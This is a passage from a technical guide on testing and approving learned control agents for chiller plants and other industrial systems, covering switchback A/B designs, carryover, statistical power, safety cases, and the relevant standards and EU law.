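Heat flows between the parts of a building, so testing a controller in one part can overestimate the savings for the whole. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates five cold days in a two-zone building in Indiana. An advanced controller ran one zone, a quarter of the floor area, and cut that zone's heating cost by 18%, from $10.17 to $8.34. It did this mostly by letting the zone cool down. Heat then flowed in from the other zone, where heating cost $1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5%.

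If energy prices change slowly and are the same in both zones, the overestimate relative to the true saving is

e = α₁₂ / α₁₀

where α₁₂ is the heat that passes between the zones per degree of temperature difference, and α₁₀ is the heat that passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example these are 90 and 45 W/°C, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious. The error is also common. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field demonstrations in commercial buildings, of which 46 controlled only part of a building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones when reporting savings.

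### Choosing a design

| Design | What the team compares | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | A period under the baseline with a later one under the agent | Anything else that changed in between |
| Matched periods | Agent hours with baseline hours at similar load and weather | Differences that nobody measured |
| Parallel machines | Two similar machines, one under each controller | Differences between the machines; shared heat, water or work |
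| Switchback | One plant that alternates between the controllers | Effects that last beyond a switch |

A before-and-after test is the simplest design to run but also the easiest to spoil. If a tenant moves out the week after the agent takes over, the drop in energy use from the empty floor looks like savings from the agent. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* compares this design with random switching, using two years of hourly data from 639 buildings and a simulated change to the chilled-water temperature. Random switching improved the accuracy of the estimated savings by a median of 74% and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. Its advantage was also clear when the buildings' operation changed for unrelated reasons. The energy data were real, but the simulated change was much simpler than a learned agent, so 36 weeks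 is only a rough guide to how long an agent's test would take.

Matching removes only the differences a team has measured. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) compares 8 days of a building running under a new controller with 22 days under the default one. The researchers estimated energy use at each outdoor temperature for both controllers and found an average saving of 1.53 MWh a day. But occupancy also changes from day to day, as Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012). They measure comfort along with energy, because a controller can save energy by providing less comfort. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of November days with a few hours in May has the same weakness.

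Running the agent and the existing controller at the same time on parallel machines avoids differences between test periods. This works well if the machines are really separate, such as two compressors on different lines. The team should swap the controllers halfway through. Otherwise, if the agent's compressor is 4% more efficient because it is newer, the test will show a 4% saving even if the agent is no better than the existing controller.

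Study design may explain some of the large savings reported in the literature. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews 12 field studies, only five of which lasted more than two weeks. Studies that controlled whole buildings and measured both controllers reported average cost savings of 15%. The average was 26% for whole buildings without a measured baseline, and 36% for measured comparisons in parts of buildings. The buildings and controllers also differed, so study design may not be the only cause. The paper also notes that even the best building models often have errors of 15% or more, as large as many of the savings, which makes a simulated baseline a poor substitute for a measured one.

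### Running a switchback test

On the three-chiller campus from the previous section, the agent has now passed the extended stage. Either the agent or the existing rules can run the whole plant, and an operator can switch between them in a minute.

The team first chooses how long each controller runs before a possible switch. This period has to be much longer than the plant takes to settle after a switch, and it should cover whole cycles of demand. One day suits many buildings. Switching at 04:00, when load is low, gives the plant time to settle before people arrive.

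It is better to group similar days into small blocks and randomise the order of the controllers within each block than to alternate them strictly. Strict alternation is easy to organise, but any other two-day routine, such as cleaning a filter every second morning, would always coincide with the same controller. OES's *Blocking in Randomized Evaluations*, a guide from a US government evaluation team, explains that blocking on characteristics that predict the result makes a randomised comparison more precise. On the campus, Monday and Tuesday could form one pair, Wednesday and Thursday another, and each Friday could be paired with the next. A coin toss would decide which day of each pair the agent gets. Operators should learn the result of the toss as late as possible. If they know that the agent will take over tomorrow, they may cool the building more tonight, and the agent will get credit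 for the cooling.

The team then discards data from the first hours after each possible switch, when the plant still reflects the earlier controller's decisions. It should discard the same hours on days when the controller stayed the same, so that the remaining data covers the same times of day for both controllers.

Adjustment for weather and load removes much of the remaining variation. If *E* is a day's electricity use, the team can fit

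ln E = a + b·(agent) + c·(outdoor temperature) + d·(humidity) + pair effect

where "agent" is 1 on the agent's days and 0 on the others. The estimated saving is 1 − e^b, so b = −0.05 means about 4.9%. The adjustment variables should be ones that the controllers cannot change. Cooling load is a doubtful choice because it depends partly on the controller. Suppose an agent uses the usual electricity per ton of cooling but overcools the building, so that it delivers 10% more cooling. At equal load the two controllers look the same, although the agent's electricity bill is 10% higher. Electricity per unit of cooling is still a useful measure of efficiency, but total electricity should appear beside it.

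Before the first day, the team signs an analysis plan that fixes all these choices, along with the margin, the length of the test and the policy version. The plan also has to specify how to count the hours after the agent hands back control during one of its own days. Those hours should count as the agent's. If the agent hands back control on the hottest afternoons and the team deletes those hours, the comparison will contain only the conditions the agent can handle. The same applies when someone switches the agent off for a demonstration or because of a complaint.

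The safety stopping rule is separate from the comparison and needs no statistics. On the campus, the staged handover's rules for interlock trips and repeated fallbacks still apply. A test that ends under those rules fails, even if the agent was 6% ahead at the time.

### Carryover

Carryover is the effect of one controller's actions on results measured after the other has taken over. To define the problem, let W_t be 1 if the agent is in control in hour *t* and 0 if the baseline is. The electricity used in that hour, Y_t, may depend on the whole sequence of controllers up to then. An owner deciding on a release wants to know

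τ = average over *t* of [Y_t(1, 1, …, 1) − Y_t(0, 0, …, 0)]

which is the difference between running the agent all the time and running the baseline all the time. Nobody can observe both for the same hour, and just after a switch the plant is in neither condition. Bojinov and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that carryover lasts at most *m* periods, so that Y_t depends only on W_{t−m} to W_t. An hour then gives usable evidence about a controller if that controller was also in charge for the previous *m* hours.

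Carryover between days can make the test show a saving that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent lets the building warm up in the evening, and removing that heat the next day takes 100 kWh. If the baseline runs the next day, the agent's measured energy use is 100 kWh too low and the baseline's is 100 kWh too high, so the test shows a difference of 200 kWh. If the agent ran every day, it would have to remove the heat itself each morning and would save nothing.

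In practice the effect fades gradually rather than stopping at a fixed hour. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) assumes that it shrinks in proportion to e^(−s/t_mix), where *s* is the time since the action and t_mix depends on the plant. Suppose a switch initially distorts electricity use by 10%, the distortion fades at this rate, and the team discards two hours of each day. If t_mix is one hour, the average distortion over the remaining 22 hours is below 0.1%. If t_mix is 12 hours, as it might be for a concrete building, the average is 3.9%, which is larger than many release margins.

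Hu and Wager show that a simple switchback, which discards nothing, converges slowly. For a test of *T* hours in periods of *l* hours, the bias from carryover is proportional to 1/l, because longer periods dilute it. The random error is proportional to √(l/T), because longer periods mean fewer of them. The best compromise is a period length proportional to T^(1/3), and the total error then shrinks as

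T^(−1/3)

instead of the usual T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, where a test without carryover would need four times as much.

Discarding the first *b* hours of each period can bring the rate back almost to T^(−1/2) if the agent's advantage in those hours resembles its advantage in the rest. If the advantage at any two times differs by at most Ψ, discarding those hours shifts the result by at most Ψb/l. Discarding two hours out of 24 with a Ψ of 12 percentage points therefore shifts it by at most one point. The risk is greater with short periods. A team that switches every four hours and discards two would lose half of the data, possibly including every morning start-up.

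Hu and Wager also offer a correction that recovers the missing hours. If the controller for each period is chosen by an independent coin toss, about half of the periods begin with the same controller still running, so their early hours contain no carryover from the other one. The correction keeps those hours and gives them double weight. It can't work with strict alternation, because every period then begins with a switch.

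How often to switch also depends on whether unexplained variation persists from one interval to the next. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first considers a case without carryover. If e₁, e₂, … are the errors in successive intervals of a day, the error of a test that switches daily depends on e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …, and that of a test that switches at every interval depends on e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − …. When a hot afternoon or a large event raises electricity use for several intervals in a row, the errors add up in the first sum and mostly cancel in the second, so frequent switching is more precise. With large carryover, switching daily or less often is better.

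Wen and colleagues recommend estimating carryover first. If it is strong, a team should use whole-day periods for each controller. If it is weak and the errors are positively correlated, the team should switch controllers as often as the process allows. They developed the method for ride-hailing and assume that each day starts afresh because few people order rides between 1 and 5 am. That assumption fails in a building that retains heat from the previous day, so most chiller plants will need periods of a day or more. A fast process such as a robot's speed control might switch every few minutes.

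Small tests need a method that doesn't rely on large-sample formulas. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which contain only 20 independent assignments. A plant that assigns a controller each day and records electricity every five minutes collects 3,456 readings in 12 days but makes only 12 assignments. If an analyst treats the readings as independent when they mostly rise and fall together within a day, the error estimate can be up to 17 times too small.

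A randomisation test calculates the p-value from the coin tosses that decided which controller ran on which day. Suppose the 12 days form six pairs, and the agent uses less electricity in all six. The six tosses could have come out in 64 ways. If the controllers made no difference, each day's electricity use would have been the same whatever the tosses, and only one of the 64 outcomes would have put the agent ahead in every pair. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/64, or 1.6%. With four pairs, it could not be below 1/16, or 6.3%, however large the saving.

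Carryover complicates this because some alternative sequences would have produced a mixture of effects that nobody observed. Liu and Zhong's test uses only stretches in which one controller ran throughout, drops the first *m* periods of each, and reassigns whole stretches. Its guarantee holds for small samples, but the team has to fix *m* and the stretch boundaries before the test.

They also provide a check on *m*. In a plant, this means comparing baseline days that followed an agent day with baseline days that followed another baseline day. A clear difference after the discarded hours means *m* is too short. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that *m* is long enough, because a short test could easily miss one. The guarantee also does not cover a team that uses the same data to choose *m* and then measure the saving.

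### How many days a test needs

Suppose that, after adjustment for weather, a day's electricity use varies with a standard deviation of 8%, and the agent truly saves 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, the number of days under each controller is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 5² ≈ 40

so the test takes about 80 days. The number rises with the square of the variation and falls with the square of the difference.

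| Difference to detect | Daily variation 4% | Daily variation 8% | Daily variation 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days each | 40 days each | 90 days each |
| 3% | 28 | 111 | 251 |
| 2% | 63 | 251 | 564 |

The difference in the formula is the true saving minus the margin. If the criterion requires a saving of at least 3% and the agent truly saves 5%, the difference is 2 percentage points, and the test needs about 500 days in total. An agent that truly saves 8% would pass the same criterion after 80 days. A team should make this calculation before it agrees on a margin, because an 80-day test would usually fail to show that the 5% agent meets the 3% criterion.

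Better adjustment for weather is often the easiest way to shorten a test, because reducing the variation from 8% to 4% cuts the length by three quarters. Pairing neighbouring days in a switchback test also helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between controllers, and 20 days per controller are enough. The same correlation lengthens a before-and-after test. If it halves with each further day, a long run of days under one controller provides only a third as much information as the same number of independent days, so the test needs 120 days per controller. The switchback test would take 40 days in total. The before-and-after test would take 240, during which other conditions would have more time to change.

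A team can estimate the variation and the correlation from a pilot that uses only the existing controller. The team takes a few months of old records, randomly labels each day "A" or "B", and runs the planned analysis. Because the same rules controlled every day, any savings the analysis finds are false. The spread of these false savings over many random labellings shows how precise the real test will be.

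### Checking results before the end

If the team checks an 80-day test every week and stops as soon as the difference is significant at 5%, it has about a 20% chance of wrongly picking a winner between two equally good controllers. Repeated checking causes this, as it does in robot trials. Standard sequential tests are designed to allow repeated checks, but according to Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)*, they can also give too many false positives when the data contain several measurements of the same unit. In a plant, every measurement comes from the same unit, so the safest input is one adjusted difference for each completed pair of days, rather than the stream of five-minute readings.

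If the team wants only a few checks, a group sequential test is simple to use. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice, demands overwhelming evidence at first and relaxes later:

| Check after | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.00005 |
| 40 days | 0.004 |
| 60 days | 0.019 |
| 80 days | 0.043 |

The chance of a false winner stays at 5% over the four checks, and the maximum length of the test rises by only about 2%. Using the same threshold at every check would stop some tests sooner but raise the maximum length by about 20%. A team that wants to look every day can use a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often anyone checks it but is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a guide for buyers of testing software, says that stopping when a Bayesian program shows a 95% probability that B is better doesn't control false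 positives unless the prior is calibrated.

The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) combines these ideas for buildings. Its method switches between control strategies at random within blocks, evaluates the data repeatedly, and ends when the results meet every stopping criterion set in advance. The researchers used it to test a software company's control strategy in a Chicago building and got an answer sooner than with conventional methods, which take one to two years. Besides statistical significance, the plan should require a minimum number of hot days and high-load hours.

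### The Google and Trane tests

The best-documented live comparison of this kind comes from the Google and Trane cooling project, which tested its agent on two chiller plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the agent and Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and sorted the rest into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the controllers within each band, then averaged the differences, weighting each by the time spent in that band.

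The agent used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. At the site whose limits the paper reports in detail, the agent kept most readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

Both savings are probably real. Three months of daily alternation gives each controller about 45 days. The paper gives no confidence interval, but if the adjusted daily variation was about 8%, as in the example above, each saving would have a 95% interval of roughly ±3.3 percentage points, and both intervals would exclude zero. The difference between the sites would not be significant, so the figures are not evidence that the agent suits one kind of building better. Daily alternation also meant that each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight, and it spread the change of season evenly over both.

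Because the order was regular, every baseline day followed an agent day, so the data contain no consecutive baseline days with which to check for carryover. Two hours is long enough for water to circulate through the pipes but may be too short for heat in walls and floors. The load bands remove some of this error, since a building that starts the day warm needs more cooling and so falls into a higher band. However, they don't help determine whether the agent's decisions changed how much cooling the building needed.

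The average saving can also mislead, because cool, low-load hours are numerous but use little energy. Suppose an agent saves 15% in 100 hours at 200 kW and 5% in 100 hours at 600 kW. The average of the percentages is 10%, but total energy use falls by only 7.5%. Luo and colleagues' description could mean an average of percentages or of kilowatts. Because their savings were larger at low load, an owner should ask which they used.

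Several features of the tests affect what the 9% and 13% mean:

- **The tuned baseline** strengthens the result, because the savings don't include the gain from tuning the old rules. Weaker comparisons can flatter an agent. Khilji and colleagues re-tested a learned job scheduler with a published improvement of 21%, and its lead over the strongest comparison controller in the released software was 3.0%.
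- **Daily retraining** means that about 45 successive policies earned the savings. The figures therefore support releasing the retraining procedure, with its daily checks, more than they support freezing the last version and installing it.
- **Software fixes** during the test have a similar effect. The cumulative saving at one site rose over the months. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from more data, that the fixes had helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement. The test cannot separate these, so the higher savings late in the test are not a safe forecast for the final version.
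- **Seasonal coverage** limits the result to the weather that occurred. The detailed breakdown for one site runs from 19 July to 1 November 2021, and the test paused for part of August. Luo and colleagues took the varied weather as a sign that the agent would work all year. The smaller savings in hot weather at high load, when a plant uses the most electricity, are a reason for caution.

The tests are good evidence that a learned agent can beat well-tuned rules on a real plant over a late summer and autumn. An owner who wants to estimate the annual bill would need a test that also covers the hottest weeks and the winter.

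### Harm that the comparison can miss

If the agent runs for 40 days without a dangerous failure, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about one every 13 days. Comparing failure rates is even harder. If the baseline trips a chiller twice a year and the agent would do so four times, an 80-day test will usually record at most one trip, which is too few to tell the two apart. Evidence about rare failures has to come from the other stages and from the interlocks.

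A switchback test also misses slow wear, because both controllers use the same machines. Suppose the agent starts the chillers six times a day and the existing rule-based controller starts them twice. If the extra starts wear the bearings, the chillers gradually use more electricity on both controllers' days, so the damage cancels out of the comparison. Hu and Wager's analysis explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist in this way. The team can instead compare counts of what causes wear, such as starts, valve movements and hours near a pressure limit. If each start costs $15 in maintenance, four extra starts a day cost about $22,000 a year, which the team can subtract from the energy savings.

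Even a statistically perfect A/B test measures the agent's effect only in the season when it runs. In Hu and Wager's example, an experiment in December 2025 estimates the effect for that December, with its holidays and weather. Applying the result to July requires a further assumption about how the system changes. The team can run a shorter test in each season, or release the agent for the tested conditions and return control to the old rules on one randomly chosen day in ten, which continues the comparison and gives up little of the agent's benefit.

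The agent may also have saved resources inside the measured boundary by using more outside it. Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by the chiller plant, which doesn't include the fans that blow air through the buildings. Warmer chilled water saves electricity at the chillers, but each cubic metre of air then picks up less cooling, so the fans may have to move more air. If the chillers save 200 kWh a day and the fans use another 120 kWh, the building saves 80 kWh. A plant might also save power by evaporating more water in its cooling towers, and a distillation column might save steam by sending a less pure product to the next unit, whose operators then have to correct it. Before the test, engineers should list everything that crosses the plant's boundary, including water, heat, product and staff time, and measure each under both controllers.

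## The decision to release: evidence file, standards and law

An A/B test can show that an agent saves energy, and a staged handover can show that operators can take control back. Whoever decides whether to release the agent still has to weigh the savings against the known failures and the gaps in the tests. That person needs all the evidence in one file, with an argument for why it is sufficient.

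### Who decides

The person who answers for the plant's safety and output, usually the plant manager, decides whether to release the agent. Developers supply evidence but should not approve their own work. The safety engineer, the head of operations and the maintenance lead each sign for the part they know. If the energy manager's budget benefits from the savings, someone else should sign for the hazards.

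CISA advises owners to define the duties of the AI developer, the equipment supplier and the integrator that connects their products. Otherwise, each company may assume that another has tested the link between the agent and the PLC.

*Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international body of inspectorates, makes a process expert responsible for the description of the model's purpose and for its acceptance criteria. Both need approval before acceptance testing starts.

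### The evidence file

The entries below are illustrative and continue the example of the three-chiller campus.

| Part | Entry for the chiller agent | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | 200 to 900 tons; at least two of three chillers available | How much of the range the tests covered |
| Hazard analysis | Running too few pumps could freeze water in a chiller; a low-temperature cut-out stops the machine | Whether operators and maintenance staff took part |
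| Exact version | Policy 14; versions of the limit software, PLC program and server | Whether the installed files match the tested ones |
| Results | One line for each release criterion, including failed and abandoned tests | Whether anyone changed a criterion after testing began |
| Known failures | After a sudden rise of 150 tons, the agent adds a pump up to ten minutes late | Whether each failure has a known cause and a restriction |
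| Fallback test | Ten rehearsals; the water peaked at 44.2 °F | Whether some started from states that the agent creates |
| Monitoring plan | Who checks which measurements, and when the old rules take over | Whether those people have time to do it |
| Signatures | Names, date, conditions and expiry date | Whether each signatory was free to refuse |

The team can identify the exact version by recording each file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Comparing hashes on installation day takes minutes and shows whether the supplier has installed a newer policy than the one the plant tested.

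The file should also show how many attempts it took to pass each test. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is not good enough. If a developer submits ten such policies and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. PIC/S would have manufacturers record which data they used for testing, when and how many times, and justify any test data they left out.

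Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, add a log of the policy's development and a log of erroneous behaviour. If the second log is empty after months of testing, the most likely explanation is that nobody was recording errors.

### The safety case

A safety case explains why the evidence in the file means that the agent is safe, which even a file of hundreds of pages can fail to do. It is a structured argument that starts from a claim, such as "this agent is safe enough for this plant", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

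Imrie and colleagues adapt an existing method, AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. Their version has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met. For a conventional learned model, the data management stage produces datasets, but a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, so the stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. The method also treats the simulator as a data source, which must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the agent the kind of readings it will receive in service.

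The paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle, also shows how a requirement can lose precision. The hazard study found that a total of about 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The resulting requirement forbids the vehicle to stay in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps, which still allows exactly 20. It also doesn't specify whether separate visits add up, so a vehicle that makes five visits of 15 steps each could pass. A reviewer should therefore compare each requirement with the hazard behind it before looking at any test results.

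The sketch below covers one hazard on the campus. Ice can burst the tubes inside a chiller and release refrigerant into the plant room. The main claim is that the agent, within its operating range, keeps this risk below the level the site accepts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know how the agent could cause freezing | Hazard analysis; search for failures in simulation | A cause that both missed |
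| The agent cannot send a forbidden command | Tests of every limit on the installed software | A later software change |
| **Weakest link: the agent triggers the cut-out less than once a year** | 124 days of control without a trip | The record is far too short |
| The cut-out works when needed | Proof tests; its own sensor and wiring | Faults that proof tests miss |
| The old rules can take over from any state the agent creates | Ten successful rehearsals | Up to 26% of takeovers could still fail |

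The 124 days consist of 12 weeks in the limited and extended stages and the agent's 40 days in an 80-day A/B test. By the 3/n rule, they support an upper limit of about nine trips a year rather than one. The evidence is weaker still because the agent controlled only one or two chillers during the first 12 weeks.

The fallback claim also rests on little evidence, but another 50 rehearsals would reduce the 26% to about 5%. Only years of operation could do the same for the trip rate. Rather than wait, the engineers can change what the argument depends on, for example by adding an ordinary PLC rule that starts another pump whenever the flow through a running chiller gets too low. They can read and test that rule, unlike the policy.

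### Independent reviewers

IEC 61508 calls for an independent person, department or organisation to assess the system, depending on how severe the possible consequences are. In Imrie and colleagues' method, an independent verification team writes the verification plan, while the developers keep their own internal tests.

PIC/S's draft would also require that nobody who has had access to the test data trains the model. In an organisation too small to separate the roles, such a person could work on training only alongside a colleague who has not had access. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, accepts the principle but wants the detailed rules removed because they may be very difficult to apply.

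For a control agent, the reviewer can choose 50 simulated scenarios after the developers have frozen the policy. Each later version needs new scenarios.

### Evidence the buyer cannot inspect

Suppliers often keep their training data, simulator and test records secret, but PIC/S's draft makes no exception for this. The manufacturer must have and review the documentation, whether it developed the model or bought it.

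A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. CISA recommends that contracts require suppliers to give explicit details of a product's AI features. It also advises buyers to:

- obtain a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program
- find out where the supplier hosts the model
- require a warning if the supplier discovers that the AI can take inappropriate action
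- ask whether the product can work without a permanent connection to the supplier
- keep control over switching the AI features off.

A further clause should forbid changes to the policy without the owner's consent, because the approval covers only the version in the file.

If the supplier still refuses access, the buyer can test the agent without looking inside it, or pay an assessor whom both sides trust to examine the records in confidence. Suppose a supplier reports 10,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the buyer has completed 300 of its own, also without a failure. The supplier's runs would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but only in a simulator that the buyer can't check. The buyer's runs support an upper limit of 1%, which the safety case should use.

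### Release with restrictions

A manager can approve the agent only for the conditions in which the evidence is good and attach a restriction to each gap. For example, if no test went above 750 tons, software hands control to the old rules at that load. If the tests missed the summer, the approval expires on 1 June unless an engineer extends it. The manager should record what evidence would justify removing each restriction, or it may become permanent because nobody reviews it.

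Software should enforce restrictions on a tool's use wherever possible, because people forget the limits of a tool that seems to work. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes a drug maker whose AI tool graded the seriousness of production incidents. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but a packaging site used it too. It looked for familiar words such as "sterile" and graded every incident at the packaging site as low or medium risk, although some should have been high.

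Staff approved every grade, and each one looked plausible by itself. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. The account is anonymous and has no figures, but it gives good reason to doubt that human approval can replace a tested operating range.

PIC/S's draft lets a manufacturer test a model less when a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer then has to monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Anyone who releases an agent in advisory mode because its tests are incomplete should plan for that monitoring.

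### Binding rules and guidance

The texts that a supplier may cite differ greatly in legal force.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA, Australia's ASD and partners | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Published and long in use | Voluntary unless a contract, regulator or law requires them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Information only |
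| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | In preparation | None yet; voluntary once published |
| ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract, regulator or law requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding from those dates |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft | None yet; inspectors would apply the final version |

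CISA's guidance is explicitly non-binding, but an owner who ignored it would have to explain why after an accident. It recommends testing outside production first, setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, which lets an investigator tell the agent's commands from an operator's. The guidance notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, which leaves plant owners to combine them with older safety standards.

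### Separating control from protection

An agent that chooses setpoints is part of the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, that system doesn't have to meet the requirements for safety functions if the protection systems are separate from it and independent of it. Most agents can therefore go into service without a safety integrity level.

Under the standards, however good the test results, an owner can't claim that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in 11 years. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction claimed for a protective function inside that system to a factor of 10. On the campus, if the PLC rule for low flow is sufficiently independent of the agent, it could reduce the supportable upper bound from nine trips a year to about 0.9, which is barely within the limit of one.

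An agent can disable an interlock over the network if its account can change the trip value or switch on a maintenance bypass, even when the interlock has its own sensor, wiring and valve. The reviewer should try both actions from the agent's account.

### AI and robot safety standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is identical to the international one. The report describes levels of AI use, the properties that make learned software hard to verify, and possible remedies, including a supervisory function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits.

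The TS 22440 series is intended to set requirements on this subject. *Artificial intelligence*, the page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three uses of AI that the document will cover: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The chiller agent belongs to the second group. Part 1 will supplement the existing safety standards, not replace them. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A supplier who claims certification to a draft should say which version the certifier used.

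Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including guards and nearby people. The 2025 edition adds the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. For a learned policy, this means that speed limits, protective stops and guards have to work whatever movement the policy commands, and a 99% success rate at seating circuit boards does not show that they do.

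### European machinery and AI law

The Machinery Regulation places duties mainly on manufacturers. A plant owner can take on those duties by changing a machine, including its software, in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard requiring further protection. Before adding an agent to an existing machine, an owner should determine whether the change would have this effect.

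The regulation allows machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, but the risk assessment has to cover how that behaviour may develop after sale. If a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body has to take part in the assessment.

The AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. According to ERTICO, a transport technology association, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

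The same law changed how these duties apply to machinery. The European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, concludes that a machine maker will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Many industrial agents may fall outside the high-risk category. In the law's explanatory recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. An agent that saves electricity at a chiller plant would normally be excluded, but one that detects a person and stops a robot would not.

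The supplier defines the intended purpose, so the buyer should check that the plant uses the agent only for that purpose. If a product is sold as an optimiser but a reactor's owner relies on it to prevent overheating, the owner is using it outside its intended purpose and may take on the supplier's duties. Recitals don't override the articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the articles, so the amended definition is easy to check.

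### Medicines manufacturing and the draft Annex 22

Inspectors check that makers of medicines follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 22 would be the first part of the EU's GMP guidelines devoted to AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the 2025 draft and expected a final text by the end of the year. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

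The draft is stricter than the other guidance on several points. A model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first measure that process. This is hard when the process relies on inspectors whose error rate nobody has recorded. ISPE objects that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible.

The draft's tests suit models that predict or classify, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. They don't show how a control agent's actions would affect the process, so a drug maker would also need the staged trials.

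### Frozen or continually learning agents

PIC/S's draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says all other models, including language models, should not be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, a frozen language model can still vary its answers, and a controller that is repeatable all day can change overnight. Google's cooling agent failed both conditions, because it retrained daily and sometimes tried a less certain action in order to learn.

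The case for allowing only frozen versions is that test results apply only to the policy that was tested. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because behaviour moves further and further from what engineers tested. It adds that learning from operation can favour common situations over rare but critical ones. For example, an agent that retrains through ten quiet months may get better at handling mild weather and worse at handling a chiller trip. Its average results would improve, so the decline might go unnoticed until the next trip.

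ISPE argues that the draft's ban would hold back innovation and that dividing uses only into critical and non-critical ignores degrees of risk. It wants the annex to set out what manufacturers must do to use learning models safely. Freezing a policy also carries risks, because the plant changes around it. The cooling agent that had adapted to a faulty sensor would have delivered water 2 °F too warm after the sensor was repaired, until someone retrained the agent.

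European regulators are reconsidering the ban. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists questions about how to validate adaptive models and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. These questions do not show that the regulators have changed their minds. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations were to present all six topics, so the public session probably favoured relaxing the ban.

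Lifting the ban might change little for language models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the draft's other demands would still be hard to meet. A manufacturer can't prove that test data are new to a model if only the supplier knows what data it was trained on, and a model's explanation of its answer may not be the real reason for it.

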